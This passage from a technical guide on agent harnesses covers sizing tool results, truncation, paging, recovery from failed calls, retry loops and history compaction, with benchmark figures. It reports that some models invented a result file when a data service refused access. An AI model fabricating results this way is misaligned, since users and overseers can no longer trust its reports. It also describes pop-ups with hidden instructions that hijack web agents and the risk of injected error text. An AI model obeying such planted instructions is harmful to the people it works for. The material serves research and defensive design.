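Suppose `find_invoices` returns 200 records with every field included, at 150 tokens per record, or 30,000 in total. The agent needs only the invoice number, customer number, amount and status, which take 25 tokens per record, or 5,000 in total. If ten more model calls follow the search, the model processes 300,000 tokens of invoices with the full records and 50,000 with the short ones. With caching at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, the full records cost about 20 cents and the short ones about 3 cents.

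The short version works only if it contains the right fields. For the earlier customer who had paid €300 of a €1,200 invoice, the four fields would leave out the amount paid. An agent that notices the omission has to make a second tool call, which requires an extra model call. The table assumes that the rest of the prompt takes 20,000 tokens, and counts the invoice data plus everything the model reads in the extra call.

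| Fields in the first result | Second tool call | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 300,000 |
| Four | None | 50,000 |
| Four plus the amount paid | None | 62,500 |
| Four | The full record of one invoice | 76,500 |
| Four | All fields of all 200 invoices | 375,000 |

Including the amount paid adds 12,500 tokens to every run. Leaving it out adds 26,500 tokens to each run in which the agent has to look up one invoice, so including it saves tokens if the agent needs it in at least about half of runs. If the agent can only get the missing field by repeating the whole search with every field included, including it from the start saves tokens even if the agent needs it in only 4% of runs. Short results are therefore much less risky when the agent has a tool that fetches a single record.

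The agent may also fail to notice the gap and ask the customer for €1,200 instead of €900. A field that can change which action is right belongs in the default result, even if it rarely does. The builder can leave out the other fields by default, add a parameter for requesting them, and list them in the tool definition so that their names are in the model's context.

### How well models read long results

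*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models answer questions about long tool results. Each result combined records from a travel-booking service into 10,000 to 80,000 tokens of JSON, the nested text format that most tools use. The table shows the highest and lowest percentages of correct answers across the four lengths tested, when the answer was in the first record.

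| Model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 64 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 57 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 72 | 6 |

Scores generally fell as the results grew, partly because of the length itself and partly because longer results gave the model more records to check when a question asked for a total or a list of matches. At 80,000 tokens, every model did better when the answer was in the eighth record than in the first.

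In a follow-up, *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 1,298 questions about JSON results and compared answering directly with writing a short Python program to find the answer. The answer was either one value, all records that met a condition, or the result of a calculation across records, such as the lowest price.

Programs gave better results for 13 of the 15 models overall, and for all 15 on filtering and calculation. Ten models did better by answering directly when looking up a single value. When GPT-4o switched from direct answers to programs, its accuracy rose by 38 points on calculations and 18 on filtering but fell by 13 on single values. Adding a schema of the result, which lists its fields and their types, helped every model write better programs. The schema didn't fully replace the data, though. A schema may show that a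 price is text without showing that every price begins with "USD", which a program must remove before comparing prices. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) offers this approach as a ready-made component that returns only the extracted answer.

These models are old, and even the best scored only about 77%. The gap between looking up a value and processing many records still suggests letting the tool do the filtering and arithmetic where possible. If `find_invoices` accepts a status and a date range, the model doesn't have to pick the unpaid invoices out of 200 records.

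### Choosing a format

JSON repeats every field name in every record. Two newer formats avoid this. TOON writes the field names once, like a table header, and TRON defines each record type once and then lists only the values. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested both formats with five open-model configurations on four tool-use benchmarks.

Kutschka and Geiger tested TOON and TRON as formats for tool definitions and results while the models still wrote their tool calls in JSON. TOON cut total tokens by 2–18% but lowered average accuracy by as much as 9 points. TRON cut total tokens by up to 27%, and its effect on average accuracy ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. TRON's largest saving and largest loss both came from Qwen3-32B without reasoning. Kutschka and Geiger didn't test results separately from definitions, so the effect of reformatting results alone is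 unknown.

Having the models write their tool calls in the new formats worked badly. On one benchmark, most models almost completely lost the ability to make several calls at once. Calls that the harness couldn't parse led to extra steps, and some configurations used 11% more tokens than with JSON.

A builder should therefore keep tool calls in JSON and remove unneeded fields before trying a new format. Removing fields cuts the result by 83% in the invoice example, whereas TOON saved at most 32% on tool results.

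### Trimming web pages

A web page has no fixed list of fields, so the harness has to decide what matters each time. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller model to do this. The harness starts with the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its contents and controls that is about a tenth as long as the underlying code. It numbers the lines and sends them to the smaller model along with the agent's goal. The smaller model returns the line ranges to keep, and the harness deletes the rest, leaving a note of how many lines it removed.

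The table gives results for an agent based on GPT-4.1 on two sets of web tasks. Costs cover the whole set.

| What the agent received | WorkArena, success | WorkArena, cost | WebArena, success | WebArena, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page, in a prompt of up to 40,000 tokens | 53.6% | $55.60 | 36.5% | $59.00 |
| Top of the page, in a prompt of up to 5,000 tokens | 44.5% | $28.30 | 29.1% | $43.50 |
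| Lines chosen by GPT-4.1-mini | 51.5% | $45.10 | 32.3% | $44.00 |
| Lines chosen by GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | $38.10 | 39.6% | $46.20 |

Choosing lines with GPT-5-mini worked about as well as giving the agent the whole page, and clearly better than cutting off the bottom of the page. But a plain keyword search that returned 400-token passages had an equally good success rate on WorkArena (53.3%) and cost less ($34.30). With 200-token passages, its success rate fell to 45.8%. The main advantage of using a model may be that the builder doesn't have to tune the passage length.

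The instructions to the smaller model also affected the agent's success rate. On 114 WebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 52.6% of the time when the smaller model was told to keep any line it was unsure about, and 39.5% when the instructions didn't mention uncertainty.

Trimming can remove something the agent needs to act. Kerboua and colleagues tested pop-ups containing hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Trimming combined with a warning in the prompt cut the share of successful attacks on GPT-4.1 from 90.4% to 1.0%, while the warning alone cut it only to 73.4%. But with both, the agent completed only 2.0% of its tasks. The smaller model that did the trimming removed the pop-up's close button because it contained the hidden instructions, so the pop-up stayed open.

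### Size limits and silent truncation

Even a well-designed tool sometimes returns far too much, so most harnesses set a limit. In the Toolathlon benchmark (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *The Tool Decathlon*), the harness cuts any result longer than 100,000 characters, stores the original, and gives the agent tools to search it or read it in pages of 10,000 characters. Oversized results appeared in about 15–35% of runs, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those runs. The long results may not have caused the failures, since an agent that is already failing at its task may be more likely to request a whole database.

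A limit of 100,000 characters is about 25,000 tokens at the usual estimate of four characters per token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that estimate can be off by 20–40% for code, JSON or languages other than English, so a builder should count tokens with the model's own tokenizer.

A limit this high only guards against unusually large results. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 tool results from coding agents whose harness had the same limit and found signs of truncation in only 0.92% of them. A typical result was about a hundredth of the limit, mainly because the tools returned short, specific output, such as one region of a file.

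Lower limits cut results much more often, so the method of cutting becomes important. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a harness that kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result. In 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and every cut left broken data. In the 742 calls examined, one field reached the model 99.3% of the time, but another field in the same results reached it only 4.7% of the time because it came late in the output and was lost when the result exceeded the limit. Cutting by rows instead kept every field at every size.

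This kind of damage is easy to miss because the same tool works correctly when a customer has few invoices. Also, if a result ends with the total number of records and a link to the next page, cutting off the end removes the only evidence that anything is missing.

A valid result can also be incomplete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, found that most problems came from tools that worked but gave only partial access to the data, with missing fields, filters or pages. An agent that took such a response as complete could make a confident scientific claim based on partial data.

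A truncation notice should include advice on what to do next. In the *TurnCost* data, agents narrowed their search in 76.9% of cases after a notice that suggested doing so, and in 44.0% after a bare truncation marker. There were only 50 bare markers, and the two kinds of notice may have appeared in different situations, but a sentence of advice adds very little text.

### Dividing a result into pages

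Paging lets the agent read a long result in parts. Vercel's *Tool Output Design* suggests returning at most 500 lines of a file or 50 search matches at a time, along with the total number of matches. The reading tool in *LongDA* (2026), a benchmark for analysing long documents, returns a short preview unless the agent requests particular lines or pages.

For the invoice agent, the first page could begin with "Invoices 1–50 of 200. This list is incomplete. For the next page, use offset 50." Putting this line before the records keeps it from being lost if the result is later truncated. The records should stay in the same order between calls, or the agent may see one invoice twice and miss another.

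Small pages can waste tokens. A list of 200 short records takes up 5,000 tokens whether the tool returns it as one page or four, but reading four pages takes three extra model calls. If each call includes a 20,000-token fixed prompt, the extra calls add at least 60,000 input tokens. Small pages make sense when the agent usually finds what it needs on the first one, so the most relevant records should come first.

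Agents often don't fetch the remaining pages of results. One agent in LOCA-bench mistook the first 100 products for the whole catalogue. In a Toolathlon task, Claude Sonnet 4 recorded only 91 of 116 entries because it hadn't gone through all the files. If the task needs every record, the harness can prevent the agent from finishing until it has fetched them all.

An empty result needs a clear message too, because the model may mistake a blank for a failure. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) suggests a short note such as "(completed with no output)". For a search, "No unpaid invoices found in 2026" is more useful because it also shows which filters the tool applied.

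### When the agent gets only an outline

A tool can return a table of contents instead of the first page and let the agent choose what to read. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur et al., 2026) tested this with a geochemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions. Agents received either the simulator's report, cut to 100,000 characters if necessary, or a list of its sections. Accuracy was lower with the list than with the report by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, but differed by less than 1 point for GPT-5.4 and two Claude models.

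Unexpectedly, the cause was a second file that showed more digits than the report. The agents could have the simulator write selected values to it. In one case the report gave a pH of 2.751, while the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 never opened the report, truncated the longer number to 2.750 and chose the wrong option. When given the list of sections, the three GPT models skipped the report in 42–60% of runs.

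To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues continued GPT-5.2's runs from the same completed simulation with each kind of result. The list still lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.4 points. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative source nearly eliminated the skipping and restored GPT-5.2's accuracy. Returning the full report whenever it fit within the limit worked about as well, so that is a sensible default, with the outline needed only for longer reports.

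### Testing a change

A test of a new size limit on tool results is informative only if some results reach the limit. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 coding tasks and found no clear difference. But the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result, so nobody could tell whether either limit had cut any results. A harness should log the original length of each result, the length it sent to the model and whether it cut anything.

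The comparison must include task success and follow-up calls as well as tokens. In the invoice example, the shorter result saves about 17 cents per run with caching. If a failed run costs the firm $5, a fall of 3.4 percentage points in the success rate cancels that saving. Detecting a fall that small from a success rate of 90% takes about 1,400 runs of each version. Even with the 330 WorkArena tasks, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 7 points either way, so FocusAgent's results can't rule out a 3.4-point loss.

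As with a failed run, replaying only the model call that reads the result takes much less compute than repeating the full run. The most useful cases to replay are those that a shorter result is likely to break. For the invoice agent, these include a part-paid invoice, a match in the last record, a match on the second page and a search with no matches. Full runs are still necessary to check whether the agent makes more follow-up calls.

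## Helping the agent recover from a failed call

Even a well-designed tool sometimes fails. It may report the failure, as when a search times out or a server rejects a badly formatted date. It may also fail silently and return a plausible but wrong value, such as a customer's old email address. The agent then has to notice the problem from the returned content alone.

### The right response to each failure

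*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts reported errors into four kinds by what the agent should do next. The table applies these kinds to the invoice agent and adds silent failures.

| Failure | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | `get_customer` returns "503 Service Unavailable" | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | `find_invoices` rejects "3 May" and asks for "2026-05-03" | Correct the argument and call again |
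| Permanent | The mail system denies permission to send | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | `find_invoices` returns "File not found" | Depends on the context |
| Silent | `get_customer` returns an old email address | Compare the value with another source before using it |

Repeating a call is safe only if the repetition does no harm. If `send_email` times out, the message may already have gone out, and a retry would then send the customer a second reminder. Woo and colleagues therefore advise encouraging retries only for tools that read data, tools that have the same effect however often they run, and tools whose system discards duplicates. In other cases, the agent should first find out what happened, for example by checking the sent-mail folder.

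### How often agents notice

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) broke one tool call per run to compare failures that the tool reported with silent ones. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with simulated services such as travel booking and a file system. The six models were a reasoning model and a standard one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. In a silent failure, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20–60% or a list with an item missing. Later calls worked normally. Another model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

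| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents flagged a problem after 26.8% of successful calls. If they raise false alarms at the same rate after faulty results, they actually detected about 88% of the reported errors and only 44% of the wrong values.

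Even two fault-free runs of the same task often ended in different states, so only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Wrong values may do harm that the 60.4% recovery rate doesn't measure, because an agent can pass a wrong number on to the user without changing the final state.

Telling models to check their results didn't help, and neither did using reasoning models. When Kraishan told two Claude models to check the result of every call, the share of wrong values they noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than standard models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about as often.

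### How a wrong identifier spreads

In the earlier example, the invoice agent wrote C-83 instead of C-88. Suppose it also has a tool for adding notes to a customer's account. The run might go like this.

| Tool call | Result | Check before the call |
|---|---|---|
| `find_invoices`, unpaid | Invoice 2041, €1,200, customer C-88, Alder Ltd | None needed |
| `get_customer`, C-83 | Aldine Ltd and its email address | Does C-83 appear in an earlier result or in the user's request? |
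| `send_email` to Aldine Ltd | Sent | Does this address belong to the customer on invoice 2041? |
| `add_note`, C-83, "Reminder sent for invoice 2041" | Saved | Does invoice 2041 belong to C-83? |

The check before `get_customer` takes the least work, since the harness only has to search the history for C-83. It could reject the call with the message "C-83 does not appear in any earlier result", reporting a failure that would otherwise be silent. Once the email has gone out, a check can only limit the damage. The false note could also mislead next month's run, because it records the reminder on the wrong customer's account.

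Checking that the number appears in the history catches only the model's own copying errors. If `find_invoices` had returned C-83 from outdated data, the number would appear in the history and the call would go through. The check before `send_email` would still catch the error if the harness looked up the invoice again in the accounting database. Comparing the company name on the invoice with the name in the customer record might catch it too.

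Kraishan recommends checking values as they enter the prompt. Woo and colleagues cite a study of outcome monitors. When a tool result violates an expected property, these monitors add a short message to it that names the property and the tools that could help. The monitors raised success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models on ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail during the task.

### Recovery rates and repeated calls

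*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) measured how often models completed a BFCL task after at least one failed call. Claude Sonnet 4 did so more than half the time and Qwen3-8B about a fifth of the time, though both models are now old. Part of the gap probably reflects general ability, because a stronger model is also more likely to get the rest of the task right.

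In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what agents do after an error. They analysed 6,617 errors in an environment with 1,780 scientific tools.

| Behaviour after an error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Responded to the error | 32.9% |
| Refined the parameters | 6.6% |
| Switched to another strategy | 15.3% |
| Avoided repeating the identical call | 35.7% |

The last figure implies that agents repeated the identical call in about 64% of cases. Weaker models were especially prone to loops. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.6 tool calls per task and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.4 calls and solved 41.3%. But across all the models, the correlation between the number of calls and success was weak (−0.18), so a high call count alone doesn't prove that an agent is stuck.

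Shen and colleagues also measured how often the action right after a mistake was correct. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this rate fell from 29% early in the run to 10% and stayed low. For Claude Sonnet 4, it rose from 40% at steps 2–3 to 57% at steps 6–7, dropped to 9% at steps 8–9 and then reached 63%. Shen and colleagues interpret the drop as a difficult phase that strong models can escape, but swings this large could also be noise if there were few errors at each step.

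Identical repeats were much rarer in Kraishan's runs. Only 0.8–1.8% of the runs with a fault contained three or more identical calls in a row, probably because the fault occurred once and a single retry could succeed. But in 12.5–22.2% of runs, the agent called the same tool at least three times in a row, mostly with different arguments. A loop detector that looks only for identical calls would miss most of this repetition. A detector that counts every call to the same tool would stop an agent that is correctly looking up 20 customers. Counting consecutive failures of the same tool avoids both problems, as long as the tool reports its failures.

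### Retry limits and unbounded loops

A few retries are usually enough for a temporary error. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time. During an outage the attempts aren't independent, and further retries mostly waste tokens. The harness can retry read-only calls itself, without calling the model or adding each error to the history.

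In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Their program flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them across 47 projects.

| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
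| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent without a limit | 7 |
| Other feedback loops | 5 |

These projects make up 0.7% of the total, but the scan could find only loops visible in the source code. It also checked for missing limits rather than for runs that never ended.

One project asks a model for a plan. If the code can't parse the answer, it discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts. When the model in an NVIDIA assistant returns an empty answer, the harness adds a request for "a real output" to the history and calls the model again, so the prompt grows with each failure. Hou and colleagues found that 19 of the 68 loops could fill the context window.

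Popular toolkits offer limits, such as `max_iterations` in LangChain and `max_turns` in OpenAI's Agents SDK, but a limit works only if it covers the loop that is repeating. A cap of ten turns on one agent doesn't stop an outer program from restarting that agent whenever its answer fails a check. Limits at different levels also multiply. If a tool makes three attempts per call, the agent calls it three times, and an outer program runs the agent three times, the total is 27 attempts.

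A cap on the whole run is still a useful last resort, but it has to be high enough for normal work. Kraishan's limit of 15 tool calls stopped 23.2% of the runs that had no fault. When the cap stops a run, the harness should report the run as unfinished, along with any actions it has already taken.

### Where the error message appears

Woo and colleagues tested whether the way the harness presents an error changes what the model does next. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In three of their five conditions, the harness adds a note that repeats the failed call and its error message, followed by one sentence of guidance. For a temporary error, for example, the guidance is that the same call should now succeed.

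| Condition | Failed call and result | Added text | Place of the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | None | |
| C1 | Kept | Guidance only | End of the tool result |
| C2 | Removed | Note and guidance | Usually the end of the earlier user message |
| C3 | Kept | Note and guidance | A user message after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | Note and guidance | A new user message |

The first experiment tested six models on 60 constructed scenarios with temporary, fixable and permanent errors. When the error appeared in the tool result without guidance (C0), five of the models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary errors, and one of these five never did. Moving the error into a note made these five respond correctly to temporary and fixable errors almost every time. Adding guidance to the tool result also helped five of the six models. When both versions included guidance, the note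 (C2) still beat the tool result (C1) for four models.

But C2 caused Llama-3.1-8B to keep calling tools after permanent errors. Telling the model not to call any tool again stopped it in none of 60 cases. When the harness kept the failed exchange and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

The second experiment therefore also tested C3 and C4. It tested seven smaller and six larger models on constructed errors, and one model from each group on 30 points taken from real coding sessions. The table shows differences in the share of correct next actions, in percentage points.

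| Comparison | Models with 3–35 billion parameters | Models with 27–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| C3 minus C2, constructed errors | +3.9 | +5.3 |
| C4 minus C3, constructed errors | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| C3 minus C2, coding sessions | +4.4 | +12.2 |
| C3 minus C0, coding sessions | +34.4 | +34.4 |

Nearly all of C3's advantage over C2 on constructed errors came from the Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of permanent errors in C0, 2% in C2 and 100% in C3. Without the two Llama models with this problem, C2 and C3 were practically equal, and Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with C3 than with C2. In the coding sessions, the gain of 4.4 points could easily be chance, and the gain of 12.2 points comes from only six sessions.

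The much larger gain over C0 suggests that adding a note matters more than its exact form. But this gain partly measures how well the model follows instructions, because the guidance specifies what to do. The harness must identify the type of error to give the right guidance.

A third experiment tested this with software that detects errors from their wording and applies C3. On ToolMaze, it raised success on reported errors by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. Qwen3-8B's success rate on temporary errors rose from 3% to 43%. The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of the reported errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. A harness given the exact kind of each fault raised success by another 17–19 points, even though it put the guidance in the tool result. On Kraishan's tasks, neither approach made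 a measurable difference.

Woo and colleagues also ran a coding agent on tasks where a data service refused access. With C3, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, Qwen3-8B invented a result file in 33% of its runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%, though each model was tested on only six tasks.

A builder can apply this by having each tool return an error type along with the message, and having the harness add the guidance for that type. C3 is a security risk because it copies tool output into a user message, which models tend to treat as more authoritative. An attacker who controls the error text could put instructions in it.

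### Keeping or removing failed attempts

Woo and colleagues cite an article in which the agent company Manus argues that failed actions should stay in the prompt, so that the model has evidence of the failure and stops repeating them. The argument against keeping them is that earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, as in the experiments on self-conditioning and wrong drafts.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect of a failed call on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The measure, called corrective gain, compares the probability of writing a call before and after it has failed:

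*G* = ln *P*(call before the failure) − ln *P*(call after the failure).

*G* was negative for all six models, averaging about −1.03 per token, so the odds of writing each token of the failed call again rose by a factor of 2.8 on average. *G* would have been positive if the error message had taught the models to avoid the call. In a choice between the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong ones, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

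To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The text of the failed call alone accounted for 83% of the effect, so the main problem was copying rather than a failure to understand the error. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks.

| What the harness does with a failed call | Tasks completed | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call |
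|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 42% | 31% |
| Keeps it and tells the model not to repeat it | 58% | 24% |
| Replaces it with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Keeps it and blocks the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |
| Deletes it | 33% | 80% |

Deleting the failed call from the prompt caused the most repetition. The model always chose the most likely next token, so restoring the earlier prompt produced the same call again. Random sampling would weaken this effect. Fewer repeats didn't lead to more completed tasks, partly because 18% of this tiny model's actions were ordinary prose instead of tool calls.

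The problem may be smaller in larger models, since the effect shrank with size within each model family. By contrast, most of the models that Woo and colleagues tested in C0 repeated calls too rarely after temporary errors. Their comparison also favours keeping the failed exchange in the context. Among the smaller models, C4 did no better overall than C2, so a new user message helped only when the failed exchange was kept. Among the larger models, the new message alone produced about two thirds of the gain.

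A sensible default is to keep the failed call in context while the agent is still dealing with the failure, and to add guidance after it. If a small model keeps copying the call, the harness can replace it with a description. Deleting the call without replacing it removes the agent's only warning that, for example, it has no permission to send email.

### Training for recovery

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a failed attempt a low reward but doesn't show the model how to continue from it. If every attempt at a task fails in the same way, there is no better attempt to learn from. Zhang and colleagues designed FISSION-GRPO to address this. It takes a failed attempt, adds a realistic error message, has the model try several continuations from that point, and rewards the better ones. For errors in a call's content, the message is written by a second model, which is given the correct call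 but must not reveal it.

Training with FISSION-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate on BFCL by 5.7 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Overall accuracy rose from 42.75% to 46.75%. When every failure produced the same generic error message, accuracy reached only 44.00%, so most of the gain depended on specific messages. The advantage remained when both methods used the same number of training updates. In one file-handling task, the original model repeated invalid calls, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning invented a parameter. The model trained with FISSION-GRPO searched for the missing file before trying again.

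Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on scientific tool use and raised its success rate from 23.4% to 30.1%. Without examples of failed calls and their corrections in the training data, the rate reached 26.6%. The 3.5-point difference is about nine of the 259 tasks, so it could be due to chance.

Training can also prevent loops without teaching recovery. In *DeepTumorVQA*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about CT scans with tools for measuring organs and looking up medical criteria. In 18% of cases, the agent reached its eight-step limit, which they classify as an action loop. After training on 20,000 correct sequences of tool calls, the rate fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 46% to 64%. The tools always returned correct values, and the training examples came from the same question templates as the test, so the agent probably learned the normal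 workflow rather than how to respond to a fault. Most of its remaining errors were wrong conclusions from correct tool results, which neither a retry limit nor an error message would catch.

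## Shortening the history

Smaller tool definitions and shorter tool results slow the growth of the prompt, but every turn still adds text, so during a long run the harness eventually has to remove some of it. *ReFold* (Su, Tian et al., 2026) cites an analysis of GitHub Copilot in which 7.8% of agent sessions triggered a summary of the history, but those sessions used 44.2% of all tokens.

### How the methods work

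Suppose the invoice agent has sent 12 of 20 reminders. Its prompt contains the user's request, a long list of invoices, 12 customer records and 12 sent emails.

The simplest method is clearing, which researchers also call masking. The harness keeps the newest tool results and replaces each older one with a short placeholder. The tool calls stay, so the model can still see that it looked up customer C-88, but not the address it got back. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent results and clears older ones only if that would free at least 20,000 tokens.

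A harness that keeps only recent turns deletes the model's older reasoning and tool calls as well. The invoice agent might then lose its record of which customers it has already emailed.

Compaction replaces old turns with a summary. When the prompt reaches a set length or the run reaches a set number of turns, the harness asks the model to summarize its work. It then builds a new prompt from the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. Any detail the model leaves out is gone from the prompt, and the next summary is built from this one. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents don't go back to the full record each time. With Claude Fable 5, summarizing 800,000 tokens of history in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

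The harness can also let the model choose when to summarize, for example after it finishes a batch of reminders. The summary loses the same kinds of detail, but ideally the agent no longer needs them by then.

Reversible folding keeps the full history outside the prompt. The harness replaces finished turns with a short note and a handle, such as a step number or file path, which the agent can use to restore the original text. The agent can still miss information if it doesn't restore the text when a later step requires it.

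The main agent can keep intermediate text out of its prompt by calling a second agent, or sub-agent, as if it were a tool, perhaps to find the right contact at one company. The sub-agent searches in its own prompt and returns only a short answer. The main agent never gets the evidence, so it can't spot a mistake in it.

### What each method does to the cache

A sub-agent leaves the main prompt's prefix intact, but the sub-agent's own prompt has to be processed from the start. The other methods change old text, which invalidates the cache from the first change onward. The table gives the resulting costs for the earlier 50-turn example at Claude Opus 5.5 prices. It assumes that 2,500 of the 3,000 tokens added per turn are tool results, that placeholders take no space and that a summary is 2,000 tokens long.

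| What the harness does | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | 4,675,000 | $18.70 | $1.74 |
| Clears each result after ten turns, one at a time | 2,725,000 | $10.90 | $6.40 |
| Clears ten old results at a time | 3,175,000 | $12.70 | $1.89 |
| Summarizes once, after 25 turns | 2,945,000 | $11.82 | $1.44 |

Clearing one result per turn cuts the tokens by 42% but makes the cached run 3.7 times as expensive, because almost every call has to reprocess the last ten turns. Clearing in batches breaks the cache only three times but still costs slightly more than removing nothing.

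Su and colleagues measured this effect on 50 coding tasks. In one run they traced, the share of the prompt read from the cache fell from 84% to 23% when the harness masked old results as they aged. The lost caching added 5.1 cents per task, or 31% of the total cost.

### Masking and summaries on coding tasks

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) compared masking with summarization on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Tool results made up about 84% of an average turn in preliminary tests, so masking alone could remove most of the old text. Masking kept the tool results from the last ten turns. Summarization condensed 21 turns at a time and also left the last ten unchanged. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

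| Model | Nothing removed | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

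Masking did about as well as summaries in the first four rows and usually cost a little less. In the last row, both methods clearly lowered the solve rate, summaries by 9 points.

Su and colleagues, by contrast, found that summaries cost less than masking. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, masking cost about 16 cents per task and summaries cost 11.4 cents, including the extra calls to write them. The tight limit and the lost caching probably explain why this result differs. Masking also can't guarantee that a prompt stays within a limit, because the model's own reasoning and tool calls still accumulate. In this comparison, 38–86% of runs exceeded the limit under the methods that didn't summarize, and none did with summaries.

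Salle and colleagues tested newer models on much longer jobs, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. No method clearly beat an ordinary summary written by the same model. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, triggering the summary at any point between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers with the lowest trigger and about 0.60 with triggers of 260,000 tokens or more.

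Using a cheaper model to write the summaries was riskier. When the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.16, to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell by more than half, to 0.18. These figures come from three papers with two runs each, so only large differences mean much. Still, they suggest retesting a method after changing the model.

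### Seven methods on three search benchmarks

Xia and colleagues compared seven methods against a plain ReAct loop, which removes nothing from the history. They repeated each test five times with a limit of 100 turns. The table gives results on BrowseComp for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and GLM-4.7. "No answer" means the run hit a limit before answering. All figures except tool calls are percentages.

| Method | Qwen3.5, correct | Tool calls | No answer | GLM-4.7, correct | Tool calls | No answer |
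|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 35.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Summarize at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 41.6 |
| Summarize every ten turns | 46.6 | 53.7 | 38.4 | 44.0 | 65.3 | 48.8 |
| Summarize when the agent struggles | 45.8 | 53.4 | 37.0 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 43.4 |
| Clear all results but the last at 32,000 tokens | 44.6 | 40.8 | 17.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
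| Keep results from the last three turns | 43.8 | 40.5 | 4.2 | 42.0 | 50.3 | 5.8 |
| Same, with a summary at 32,000 tokens | 48.2 | 46.8 | 17.6 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 12.8 |
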